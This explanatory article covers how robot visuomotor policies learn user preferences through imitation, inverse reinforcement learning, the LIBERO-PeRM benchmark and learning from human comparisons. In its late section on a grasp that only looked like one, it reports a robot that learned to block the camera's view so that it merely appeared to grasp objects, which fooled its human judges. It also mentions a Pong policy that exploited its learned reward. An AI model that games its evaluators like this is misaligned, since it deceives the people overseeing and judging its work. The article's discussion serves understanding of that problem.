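# Aligning robot visuomotor policies with users' hard-to-specify values and preferences

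## Robots that act from camera images, and why users' wishes are hard to specify

A visuomotor policy is a learned program that repeatedly turns camera images, usually together with the current positions of the robot's joints, into motor commands until the task ends. "Policy" is an ordinary robotics term, which the newsletter Construction Physics explains as something that maps inputs, such as sensor data and instructions, to robot actions. Visuomotor policies can now finish a fair number of household tasks. Whether they do so in the way the person in the house would like is a separate and difficult question, because that person can seldom say in advance what the right way would be.

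In older robot designs, one component estimates where the cup is, another plans a path and another drives the motors, and engineers build much of this by hand. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested whether training perception and control together would work better than training them separately. They trained neural networks that converted raw images directly into motor torques. Those networks had 92,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Current networks can have billions and take in more kinds of sensor data. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the company Figure, describes a humanoid robot that takes input from cameras in its head and palms, touch sensors in its fingertips and the positions of all its joints. The outputs are commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

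A robot run by a visuomotor policy is harder to adjust on request than the older kind. An engineer could find and edit the rule that set where an older robot's hand should close, but a visuomotor policy contains no such rule.

### Learning by imitation

Most of these policies are trained by behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer stores the images and commands at every moment. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image is close to the command the person gave. Formally, training maximises the average of log π(a | o) over the recordings, where π is the policy, o is the robot's observation and a is the demonstrator's next action. The objective has no other terms, so it doesn't measure whether anybody liked the action.

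In its simplest form this is a regression problem, and plain regression fails when there are two good ways to do a task. To push a block from below, for example, a robot arm can first go round it on the left or on the right, but a network that outputs the average of the two routes drives straight into the block. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoid this with a technique from image generation. During training they add random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. At run time the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until a short, clean sequence of actions remains. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process. On a real robot, ten noise-removal steps took about a tenth of a second. Because the starting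 noise is random, the same scene can lead to different action sequences. In the block-pushing test, the policy learned both routes and committed to one within each rollout (one execution of a policy from start to end). Chi and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take instructions in words as well as camera images. Google introduced the type with *RT-2* (2023), a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) trained further on robot data, with the robot's actions written as text. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, human operators had supplied more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Given a camera image and a request, such as moving a can to a photograph of a singer, the model produced a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, rotation and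 opening. Even the smallest version produced only about five actions a second, so later models generate up to 50 actions at once, using a technique related to diffusion. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* promotes replacing VLAs with policies built on video-predicting models. Although VLAs take instructions in words, they still learn by imitation. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a VLA with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence, and it gives the training objective as the log-probability of the recorded actions, given recent images and a prompt.

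As of autumn 2026, such robots are promising but unreliable. Figure reported in September that its humanoid completed 56% of its attempts at tidying, towel folding and bed-making in 30 homes new to it. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that this result has had no independent peer review. The rival firm 1X is taking orders for a home robot that will arrive with basic autonomy and have a human expert control it remotely for the harder chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

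According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure counted a towel as folded if its four corners met to within about an inch in at most three minutes. It counted a partly finished task as a failure, along with any run in which a person stepped in for safety. The test was strict but covered only one way of folding, so it made no allowance for a household that folds its towels in thirds.

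### What imitation leaves open

Take an invented case. A company records 100 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a cup. In 60 of them the operator grips the rim, in 40 the handle, and every cup leaves the table safely. Let p be the probability that the trained policy goes for the rim. Leaving aside the finer details of the movement, behaviour cloning then seeks the p that makes

60 log p + 40 log(1 − p)

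as large as possible, and the maximum lies at p = 0.6. So the policy grips the rim about 60% of the time. It has copied the operators' habits in their proportions, and anyone who tests it by counting lifted cups will report 100% success. A user who wants her cups held by the handle, since she drinks from the rim, gets her wish four times in ten. The chance that ten cups in a row go her way is 0.4 to the tenth power, about one in ten thousand.

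More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Ten thousand demonstrations with the same split put the maximum in the same place, only more precisely. Real policies do deviate from the 60% figure. If the operator who favoured handles happened to use the blue cups, the policy may associate the handle grasp with blue. Some network designs also reproduce one habit too often and another too rarely. In the block-pushing test, two of the older methods that Chi and colleagues ran were biased towards one route. These deviations bring the policy closer to what this particular user wants only by luck.

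In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a real robot arm handling a bag of chips. The arm had learned by imitating a varied group of operators. The user wanted it to hold the bag by the edges to keep the chips whole, but it often squeezed the middle. They argue that imitation is only a "proxy" for the true goal, which is to do what the person would score highly.

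The company could have solved this by recording the right demonstrations, but only if somebody had known beforehand that the grasp mattered and which grasp was wanted. The operators who recorded the cup demonstrations had no reason to think about the grasp, because their task was only to lift the cups.

### Success, preference and value

The cup example mixes task success, end-user preferences, and values. Task success is whether the cup gets where it should go. An end-user preference is how the person being served wants it to get there. Values are broader concerns, such as care for property or hygiene.

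*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for personalised robots, defines a preference as a variable independent of the task goal that selects among movements that would all achieve that goal. If the task is to put a mug on the table, a preference might be that the handle face outward. *TacStyle* (2026) makes the same distinction between a task, such as pushing a door, and a style, such as slowly or forcefully. The distinction is less firm than either definition suggests, because it depends on who wrote the success criterion. A robot that crushes a bag of chips while picking it up has succeeded in a way the user dislikes if the task was to lift the bag, but it has failed if the task was to bring somebody a snack.

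Values apply to more situations than preferences do. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, which comes close to a value, the robot is told that the user likes to protect table surfaces and should conclude that the mug belongs on a coaster. The same concern applies to hot pans and wet vases. Likewise, the woman who wants her cups held by the handle probably also wants the floor sponge kept away from the chopping board, which a robot can't learn from demonstrations of cup-lifting alone. Most experiments measure preferences about how a task is carried out, because a camera or a distance calculation can determine whether, for example, the handle faced outward. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the robot would act on the concern behind the preference when the objects change.

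### Why users cannot simply write it down

Even concrete preferences are hard to list in full, partly because they depend on context. The woman who wants the robot to hold a cup by the handle when it sets the table may want it to leave the handle free for her when it passes her the cup. A rule that covers both cases needs an exception, and a cup of boiling tea may need another.

People also notice many of their preferences only when something violates them. Few people would think to tell a robot not to squeeze a bag of chips in the middle until they had watched a robot do it. People rarely have to tell each other this, because the other person also eats chips and knows not to crush them.

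A user may recognise what she wants, such as a well-folded shirt, without being able to describe it. Ai and colleagues point out that the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and that the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to express in language at all. They supplement the instruction with pictures of how the scene should look a moment later, which helps when a person or another model can produce the right picture. Tian and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the user's own way of seeing. Her preferences depend on particular visual features, but the robot does not know at the outset which ones, and she may never have named them herself.

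One user may want a door closed quietly while another wants it closed immediately, so a default that suits the average user may suit nobody in a given household. *TacStyle* therefore treats the user's style as an unknown that the policy must learn from demonstrations and prompts. These include relative prompts such as "more gently than before", which the policy can't interpret without a record of what came before.

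These difficulties also limit the evidence. Li and colleagues test only preferences that can be put into words and scored automatically by a program. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out the preferences that are hardest to specify.

### Rewards, and how they go wrong

The usual way to make "what the user wants" precise is a reward, a number for each moment of a rollout that is higher the better things are going. Tian and colleagues assume that the human has such a reward in mind and that the robot does not know it. Given some reward r, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

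r(o₀) + γ r(o₁) + γ² r(o₂) + …

where o₀, o₁ and so on are the successive camera images and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since nobody can read r out of a person's head, developers write one by hand, infer one from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning), or train a reward model, a learned function that scores rollouts or images in place of the user's judgement. Training on a reward normally begins from a policy that can already do the task. This starting point is the reference policy, and many methods penalise the new policy for straying far from it, so that the robot does not learn to spare the rim by never lifting a cup.

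Reward misspecification is a gap between the objective the robot trains on and what the user wants. Even a simple reward for lifting the cup can create this gap. Suppose an engineer sets the reward to 1 at the moment the cup leaves the table and to 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If a rim grasp takes 50 time steps and a handle grasp takes 80, their discounted returns are 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and 0.99⁸⁰, about 0.45. The best policy under this reward therefore grips the rim every time. Training has reduced handle grasps from 40% to none, while the success rate is still 100%.

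Learned rewards can fail in the same way. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, a robot pushed objects to a goal for a user who wanted them kept out of one zone. A reward based on visual progress towards the goal gave high scores to runs in which the robot pushed objects through that zone.

### Four places for a preference to enter

The company can train the robot to follow a user's wish about the cup by changing the demonstrations, either recording handle grasps for this user or discarding the rim grasps it has. It can also change the reward so that handle grasps score higher, then train the policy on that score. A third option is to use preference data to tune the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, directly. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) compares several objectives for tuning a diffusion policy this way.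 All of these methods involve training, and *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a policy for every new preference is impractical once the robot is in use.

Users' wishes can also be applied at run time, through an instruction or through policy steering, which changes what a trained policy does without retraining it. In the simplest version, the robot draws several plans from its policy and carries out the one that suits the user. With the cup policy, five independent draws include at least one handle grasp about 92% of the time. If the operators had used the handle in only one demonstration out of 100, the figure would be about 5%. More elaborate methods also depend on the diversity of the initial policy. *PrefPI* (2026), which steers policies by relative preferences and aims to reach behaviour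 outside their usual range, names this dependence as a key limitation.

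## Showing the robot what is wanted: the LIBERO-PeRM tests

The most direct way to give a robot a preference is to demonstrate it. A user who can't describe how she wants her coffee carried can still guide the robot's arm across the table while a computer records the motion. But the recording captures speed, height, route and grip together, and the robot has to infer which of these she cared about.

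### Inferring the reward behind a demonstration

Behaviour cloning copies all of these together, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the method, which searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. A robot that found the right reward could plan for situations nobody had demonstrated.

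Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the approach with driving. Both could drive competently, but neither felt able to write down a reward for driving well, since that would mean putting exact weights on following distance, speed, choice of lane and so on. They assume that the expert's reward has the form

R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists known features of the situation s, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and w lists the unknown weights. Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that a policy π can expect to collect, and μ_E the same total for the expert. The expected return of π is then w · μ(π). If training finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for every w of length at most 1

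|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

So the policy does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though nobody has identified that standard.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and repeats until the margin is smaller than ε. Abbeel and Ng tried it in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. In every case the learned policy visibly reproduced the style. The weights usually made sense too. For example, a collision had a weight of about −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the style of hitting as many cars as possible.

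The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still says that the method only has to match the expert's features, not recover the true weights. Tian and colleagues later turned feature matching into a reward computed from images. But the guarantee depends on which features are listed. If φ has no entry for how the robot grips a cup, a policy can match the expert on every listed feature and still hold the cup by the rim.

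Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different weights fit the same behaviour. Even weights of zero do, because they make every path equally good, including the demonstrated one. Their answer is to give each path ζ the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where f(ζ) adds up the features along the path, θ holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. Training raises the weight of a feature when the demonstrations contain more of it than the model's own paths do, and lowers it in the opposite case. Imperfect demonstrations do no great harm, because the model treats a poor path as unlikely rather than impossible.

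Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most probable route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.38% for the fastest route. The difference is modest, but it reflects preferences the drivers never had to state.

### One path, two rewards

The formula gives how likely each path is under a given reward, but it doesn't determine which reward the user has. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an arm carrying a mug past a laptop. If the user guides the arm in a curve around the laptop, the robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the user, do both, or just move in curves.

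As an example with invented numbers, suppose the laptop stands on the straight line from start to goal, and the user sits 60 cm to one side of it. The robot can go straight over the laptop or take a curve that bulges 30 cm towards the user. At the midpoint of the route, reward A gives one point for every 10 cm between mug and laptop, while reward B subtracts one point for every 10 cm between mug and user.

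| | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A, laptop on the line | 0 | 3 |
| Reward B, laptop on the line | −6 | −3 |
| Reward A, laptop moved 30 cm towards the user | 3 | 0 |
| Reward B, laptop moved 30 cm towards the user | −6 | −3 |

When the laptop is on the straight line, the curve scores three points higher than the line under both rewards. By the formula above, a user with either reward would choose the curve with probability e³/(1 + e³), about 95%. A thousand demonstrations in this scene would therefore look the same whichever reward she had. Once somebody moves the laptop, a robot with reward A goes straight, while a robot with reward B carries the coffee over the keyboard.

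*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this kind of ambiguity, which remains even with infinite data. Some of it is harmless. For example, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists rescaling as one source, and doubling every reward does not change which decisions are optimal. The ambiguity in the laptop case matters because the two rewards lead to different behaviour in a new scene. A demonstration in that scene would resolve it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses reducing ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks, or demonstrations with other kinds of data.

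A user's limited attention also makes demonstrations harder to interpret. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who concentrates so hard on keeping a cup upright that its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The demonstrations don't show whether she was indifferent to the distance or too busy to control it. The paper's version of the formula multiplies each weight θᵢ by βᵢ, which represents how carefully she attended to feature i. When βᵢ is zero, the product is zero whatever the value of θᵢ, so the demonstrations contain no information about that weight.

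Their robot therefore looks for relevant features that vary widely, names them to the user and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, as a share of the range between the worst and best movements, whereas unguided ones made it worse by 0.018. The gain is small, and in this experiment the explanation always named the right feature, which a robot in use wouldn't always do. The unguided result is more informative, because the participants had just heard all four objectives and their demonstrations still failed to convey them.

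Hwang and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by pairing each demonstration with an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. LIBERO-PeRM likewise pairs every demonstration of a preference with words that name it. The robot no longer has to infer which preference the user has, but it still has to learn which movements satisfy it.

### How LIBERO-PeRM works

The underlying LIBERO tasks are simulated jobs for a robot arm, each with an instruction in words. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes four groups of them, which vary the layout, the objects, the goals, or all three. Li and colleagues add preferences that leave the goals of these tasks unchanged. They distinguish three kinds:

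- A motion preference constrains the path, for example by having the robot speed up or keep away from the stove. There are 8 of these.
- A skill preference changes how the robot carries out one step, for example by having it pick up a mug by the handle, or push an object instead of lifting it. There are 14.
- A user profile is background knowledge about the person that affects which object or place the robot should choose. A user may prefer dairy products, or keep kitchenware in the middle drawer. There are 15.

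That makes 37 single preferences, and Li and colleagues add 18 combinations of two. Together, the preferences, instructions and layouts make 312 tasks, including some with no preference for comparison.

Software produced nearly all the demonstrations. For each task, a vision-language model edited the scene as little as possible so that the preference could make a difference, such as by adding a red object for a user who likes red. It then wrote two plans for the same instruction, one with the preference and one without, and a program carried out both using a library of recorded skills. A person demonstrated each skill once, and a motion planner turned the key points of that demonstration into many variants with different starting positions. People then reviewed samples of the finished demonstrations. In a survey of 15 participants, the demonstrations scored 9.11 out of 10 for human-likeness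 and the preferences 8.35 for plausibility. These demonstrations have none of the lapses of attention that Merker and colleagues describe, so the tests measure how well a policy learns from unusually consistent demonstrations.

Scoring depends on the kind of preference. A program can compute speeds and distances from the path. For skills it checks key points of the movement, and a vision-language model inspects the images, for example to see whether the gripper closed on the handle. For user profiles, a program checks which objects the robot handled. Each run n then receives a label dₙ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and the satisfaction score over N runs is

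SA = (1/N) Σ sₙ dₙ

where sₙ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. A robot that picks up the mug by its handle and then drops it scores zero.

### Policies without preference training

Li and colleagues first gave six existing VLAs a task and a preference in the same prompt, with no training on preferences. The strongest, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed nearly all the tasks but mostly did not do them the way the user wanted. It completed 97.6% of the tasks when the prompt included no preference. With a motion preference, it completed 97.50%, but its satisfaction score was only 24.38%. With a skill preference, it completed every task and scored 25.00% on satisfaction.

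Those two scores are, after rounding, a quarter of the success rates, as they would be if every successful run had received the label 1/4, the lowest above zero. In that case, π0.5 may never have followed the preference properly, and the 25% doesn't mean that it did so one time in four.

With a user profile, π0.5 completed 19.12% of the tasks, and two of the other policies completed none. The satisfaction score was also 19.12%, and the two figures match for all six policies. Apparently a robot that picked the wrong object failed the task as well as the preference, so the profile is part of the goal in these tasks. With the other two kinds of preference, a policy could ignore the profile and still complete the task. The wording may also have lowered the completion rates, because Li and colleagues kept the original instructions for the runs without preferences but made the profile instructions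 vaguer so that they would fit either object. The 19.12% therefore shows that π0.5 can't use a profile to fill in a vague instruction, but it is weaker evidence about preferences in the narrow sense, which leave the goal unchanged.

The published overall satisfaction score for π0.5 is 37.92%, which can't be the average of its scores in the three categories because it is higher than all of them. The category figures are the safer guide. The six policies don't include π0.7, the same company's newer model.

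### What training on demonstrations adds

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on the preference demonstrations using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They compared three recipes: preference data only, preference data combined with ordinary LIBERO demonstrations (mixed training), and ordinary demonstrations followed by preference data (sequential training). The table gives satisfaction scores in per cent.

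| π0.5 | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.38 | 25.00 | 19.12 |
| Preference data only | 85.37 | 76.67 | 85.22 |
| Mixed training | 66.06 | 89.29 | 91.33 |
| Sequential training | 67.44 | 72.14 | 81.00 |
| Preference data only, tested in new layouts | 43.43 | 26.94 | 20.58 |

Demonstrations clearly work on tasks and layouts from the training set. If a user wants her mug held by the handle and her kitchen was in the training data, the robot would now usually hold it that way.

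She would also want the robot to do ordinary chores when she hasn't expressed any preference. After sequential training, the policy completed only 52.33% of the tasks without preferences, presumably because the later training overwrote some of what it had learned before. With mixed training, it completed 91.00%.

However, mixed training lowered success on motion-preference tasks to 66.88%, from 90.00% with preference data alone. When the mixed policy did finish a motion task, it nearly always finished it in the requested way. Dividing satisfaction by success gives the average label among successful runs, which rose from 0.95 to 0.99. The ordinary demonstrations therefore do not seem to have pulled the policy back towards ordinary speeds and routes, since it would then have kept completing the tasks but stopped satisfying the preferences. It is unclear why the policy completed fewer motion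 tasks. Success over all preference tasks hardly changed, from 84.96% to 84.55%, because results on skill and profile preferences improved.

Preference data alone did better for a user who cares mainly about speed and clearance, but mixing looks preferable if the robot must also do chores without special requests. Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times but ran each training recipe only once, so a second training run might shift a gap of twenty points somewhat.

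Mixed training also helped in a set of tests with indirect requests. One prompt mentions that the mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, which implies that the robot should take it by the handle. Another says that guests are waiting for the food, which implies that the robot should be quick. π0.5 scored 42.64% on such prompts when trained on preference data alone and 70.07% with mixed training. These prompts are closer to how people talk, although the preference behind each hint is still one from the list.

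### More data, new layouts and new tasks

More demonstrations helped, but their variety mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues spread about 2,250 demonstrations over two, three or five layouts. Using five layouts, with fewer demonstrations of each, gave better results than using two. Performance also improved when they kept three layouts and added runs of the same tasks without the preference.

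The laptop example suggests why. In a single layout, "keep away from the stove" and "keep to the left" may describe the same path. Moving the stove separates them, which more recordings of the same path can't do. A matching run without the preference helps for a similar reason, because any difference between the two runs is probably due to the preference.

Even so, the policy trained on preference data alone generalized poorly. When Li and colleagues tested it on the same tasks and preferences in layouts it had not seen, success fell from 84.96% to 37.49% and satisfaction from 82.48% to 28.36%. As the table shows, skill and profile satisfaction dropped almost to the level of the untrained policy, which had at least completed its skill tasks. Most of the loss came from runs in which the robot failed the task. The average label among successful runs also fell, from 0.97 to 0.76, so the robot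 satisfied preferences less well even when it completed the task. Training on more data improved results in new layouts, but they stayed low when the task was also new.

This is a serious limitation for a home robot, because the manufacturer can't record demonstrations in every kitchen, and a user who has shown the robot how to hold a mug will expect it to hold a jug the same way.

### Combining preferences, and conflicts between them

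Users rarely have just one preference. Li and colleagues trained a policy on two preferences separately and then asked for both at once. It completed the task and satisfied both in 25.0% of runs. In the reverse test, the policy saw demonstrations of a combined preference, such as "quickly and by the handle", and of one part, "quickly", and was then asked for the other part alone. A person could easily work out what "by the handle" means from those examples. The policy completed 37.5% of such tasks but scored 0.0% for satisfaction. It seems to have learned each prompt as a separate pattern of movement, without learning the individual preferences within it.

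Preferences can also contradict each other, as when a prompt asks for both "speed up" and "slow down". Li and colleagues count such a run as satisfactory if it satisfies either preference. Under this generous rule, the policy completed 66.00% of the tasks and scored 47.75%, and it did not consistently favour either side. When a preference contradicted the task itself, the policy did not usefully resolve the conflict. It followed the task in 33.3% of runs, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. These percentages would match 8, 7 and 9 runs out of 24, so the sample may be small.

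When a user asks for two incompatible things, the sensible response would often be to ask about the conflict. LIBERO-PeRM doesn't test whether a policy detects a conflict or asks about it at the right time. The method of Merker and colleagues generates questions, but about features that the demonstrations left unclear rather than about incompatible requests.

### An easier problem than the real one

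Li and colleagues included only preferences that people can put into words and a program can measure, so the tests leave out cases like the well-folded shirt whose owner can't say what makes it well folded. Each preference also had to fit the existing LIBERO scenes and apply to several tasks or layouts. The tests exclude preferences that change over time and anything the robot would have to infer from earlier interactions with the user. All the tests run in simulation.

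Within these limits, adding a preference that applies to five tasks takes only about 20 minutes of work, which covers one demonstration, a sentence describing how to measure satisfaction, and a few trial runs. This assumes that somebody already knows what the preference is.

In this respect LIBERO-PeRM is easier than a household, because the prompt states the preference and clean demonstrations show what it means. A policy that can't satisfy "pick by the handle" even here is unlikely to infer an unstated preference from a few careless demonstrations. A low score may, however, reflect an inability to do the task rather than a failure to follow the preference. Some preferences, such as throwing an object instead of placing it, demand physical skill, and in new layouts the fine-tuned policy often failed the task itself. The untrained π0.5 is a clearer case of failing to follow preferences, because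 it completed nearly every motion and skill task, but not in the requested way.

A high score would prove less than a low one, because it would show only that a robot can carry out a preference somebody has already identified, named and demonstrated. A user who discovers what she wants only when she sees the robot get it wrong can't describe or demonstrate it beforehand, though she may well be able to say which of two attempts she liked better.

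## Asking which of two attempts is better: the 2017 experiments on learned rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train machines from people's choices between two attempts. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, for example because the robot's body is very unlike a human one. Earlier researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings, mostly in small problems with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, which let them try much harder tasks.

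### The training loop

The robot starts with a random policy, and a computer cuts recordings of its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says she can't tell, in which case the computer discards the pair. The computer then fits a reward model to all the answers so far. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward. The next clips show the adjusted policy's behaviour.

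The reward model saves most of the human labour because it can score every moment of the robot's practice, while the person sees only a small sample. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a policy learning a simulated backflip practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, while the person worked for less than an hour.

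The choice of clips also matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.

### From choices to a reward

Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of two clips, each summed over all moments in the clip. The method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

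P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It resembles the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, but with only two paths to choose from. The probability depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂, much as the chance that one chess player beats another depends on the difference between their Elo ratings.

Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss

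loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ]

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives a total of 1 to a clip in which the robot takes a cup by the handle, and 2 to a clip in which it takes the cup by the rim. The user picks the handle clip. The model gave this answer a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e²), about 0.27, so the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training raises the handle clip's total and lowers the other's. Once the totals have swapped, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Another answer like this would change the model less, because the gradient on each total is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the user didn't choose.

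People also sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the predicted probability of an answer from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%, and so limits how much one careless answer can distort the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but uses it to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

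### What the method learned

Christiano and colleagues first chose tasks that already had a reward written by programmers. They hid this reward during training and used it afterwards to measure the result. Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots, such as a four-legged walker, and seven were Atari video games.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, although their progress was less stable. People's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as error-free answers computed from the true reward, except on the four-legged walker. There they were more useful, apparently because the judges had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 computed answers, robots trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true one. The learned reward may have given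 earlier credit for promising behaviour, although Christiano and colleagues add in the published version that technical differences in training could also explain the gap.

The games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game. In some games, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained on the true reward, but in Q*bert the agent failed to beat the first level, where short clips may have been too confusing to judge. Each result based on human comparisons comes from a single training run.

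The contractors who judged the clips followed written instructions about what counted as better, so these tests measured how well the method transmits a known goal, not whether it can discover a person's own taste. The backflip experiment came closer to testing that, because no reward for a backflip existed. One of the researchers judged about 900 pairs, and a one-legged simulated robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked too, but they found the resulting backflips much less elegant. With 800 comparisons, another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg.

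Only the game-playing policies worked from images. They and their reward models received four successive images of 84 by 84 pixels. The simulated robots' policies apparently received a list of numbers. OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward, for example, takes the body's height and rotation speed directly from such a list. None of the fifteen benchmark tasks therefore tested a robot controlled from camera images, so the experiments support the learning method more than its use in visuomotor policies.

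The timing of the comparisons made a large difference. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Comparisons made during training can correct such behaviour because the judge sees it.

### A grasp that only looked like one

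OpenAI's article also describes a failure that more questions of the same kind would not have corrected. A robot was supposed to grasp objects, and a person judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

The learning method worked as designed. A false grasp looked like a real one from that camera angle, so the judge preferred clips that contained it. The reward model fitted her answers, and training made the false grasp more frequent. The robot did not need to intend to deceive, because the false grasp won comparisons and was presumably easier to find by trial and error than a real one.

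OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth. That was a good fix for this task, but someone first had to notice that the gripper wasn't holding the object.

A comparison records which clip looked better to the judge, given what she could see. Christiano and colleagues ran into the same limit when they prepared the simulated robots. The original rewards for those tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), but the researchers removed the penalty because nobody can see torque in a video. Similarly, a user who compares two clips of a kitchen robot closing a jar can't tell which lid will be too tight for her to open. A second camera would have exposed the false grasp, but to judge the lid she would have to try the jar herself before answering.

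### One bit per answer

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, or more if a tie counts as a third answer. Without ties, the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot contain at most about 88 bytes. An answer carries a full bit only if both choices were equally likely beforehand. If the robot could already predict the answer with 95% confidence, the answer adds less than 0.3 bits on average.

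Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, made the robot choose its questions to get as much as possible from each answer. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights w and updates it after every answer. As Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) explain in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the next question is the one that maximises

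min { E[1 − P(answer 1 | w)], E[1 − P(answer 2 | w)] }

where E is the average over the current distribution. Each term measures how much of the distribution the robot can expect to rule out if it gets that answer. Taking the smaller one guards against the less helpful reply.

In the laptop example, suppose the robot considers the two rewards equally likely. Reward A favours distance from the laptop, and reward B favours closeness to the user. The robot can ask her to compare the straight path with the one that curves towards her. While the laptop stands on the straight line, she would choose the curve with 95% probability under either reward, so the expression above is only 0.05 and her answer leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. Once the laptop has moved 30 cm towards her, it lies under the curve. She would then choose the straight path with 95% probability under reward A, but still choose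 the curve with 95% probability under reward B. The expression is now 0.5, and a single answer raises the robot's confidence in the right reward from 50% to about 95%, assuming she chooses the path that is more likely under that reward. The method can find this question because it searches over starting situations as well as movements.

Taken literally, the expression also gives 0.5 to a pair of identical movements, since any user would choose between them at random. A good question must therefore also offer options that the person can tell apart.

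In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new ones. They also tested it with real people. But choosing questions actively does not always help. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule, selecting questions on which three reward models disagreed, and it did worse than random questions on some of their tasks.

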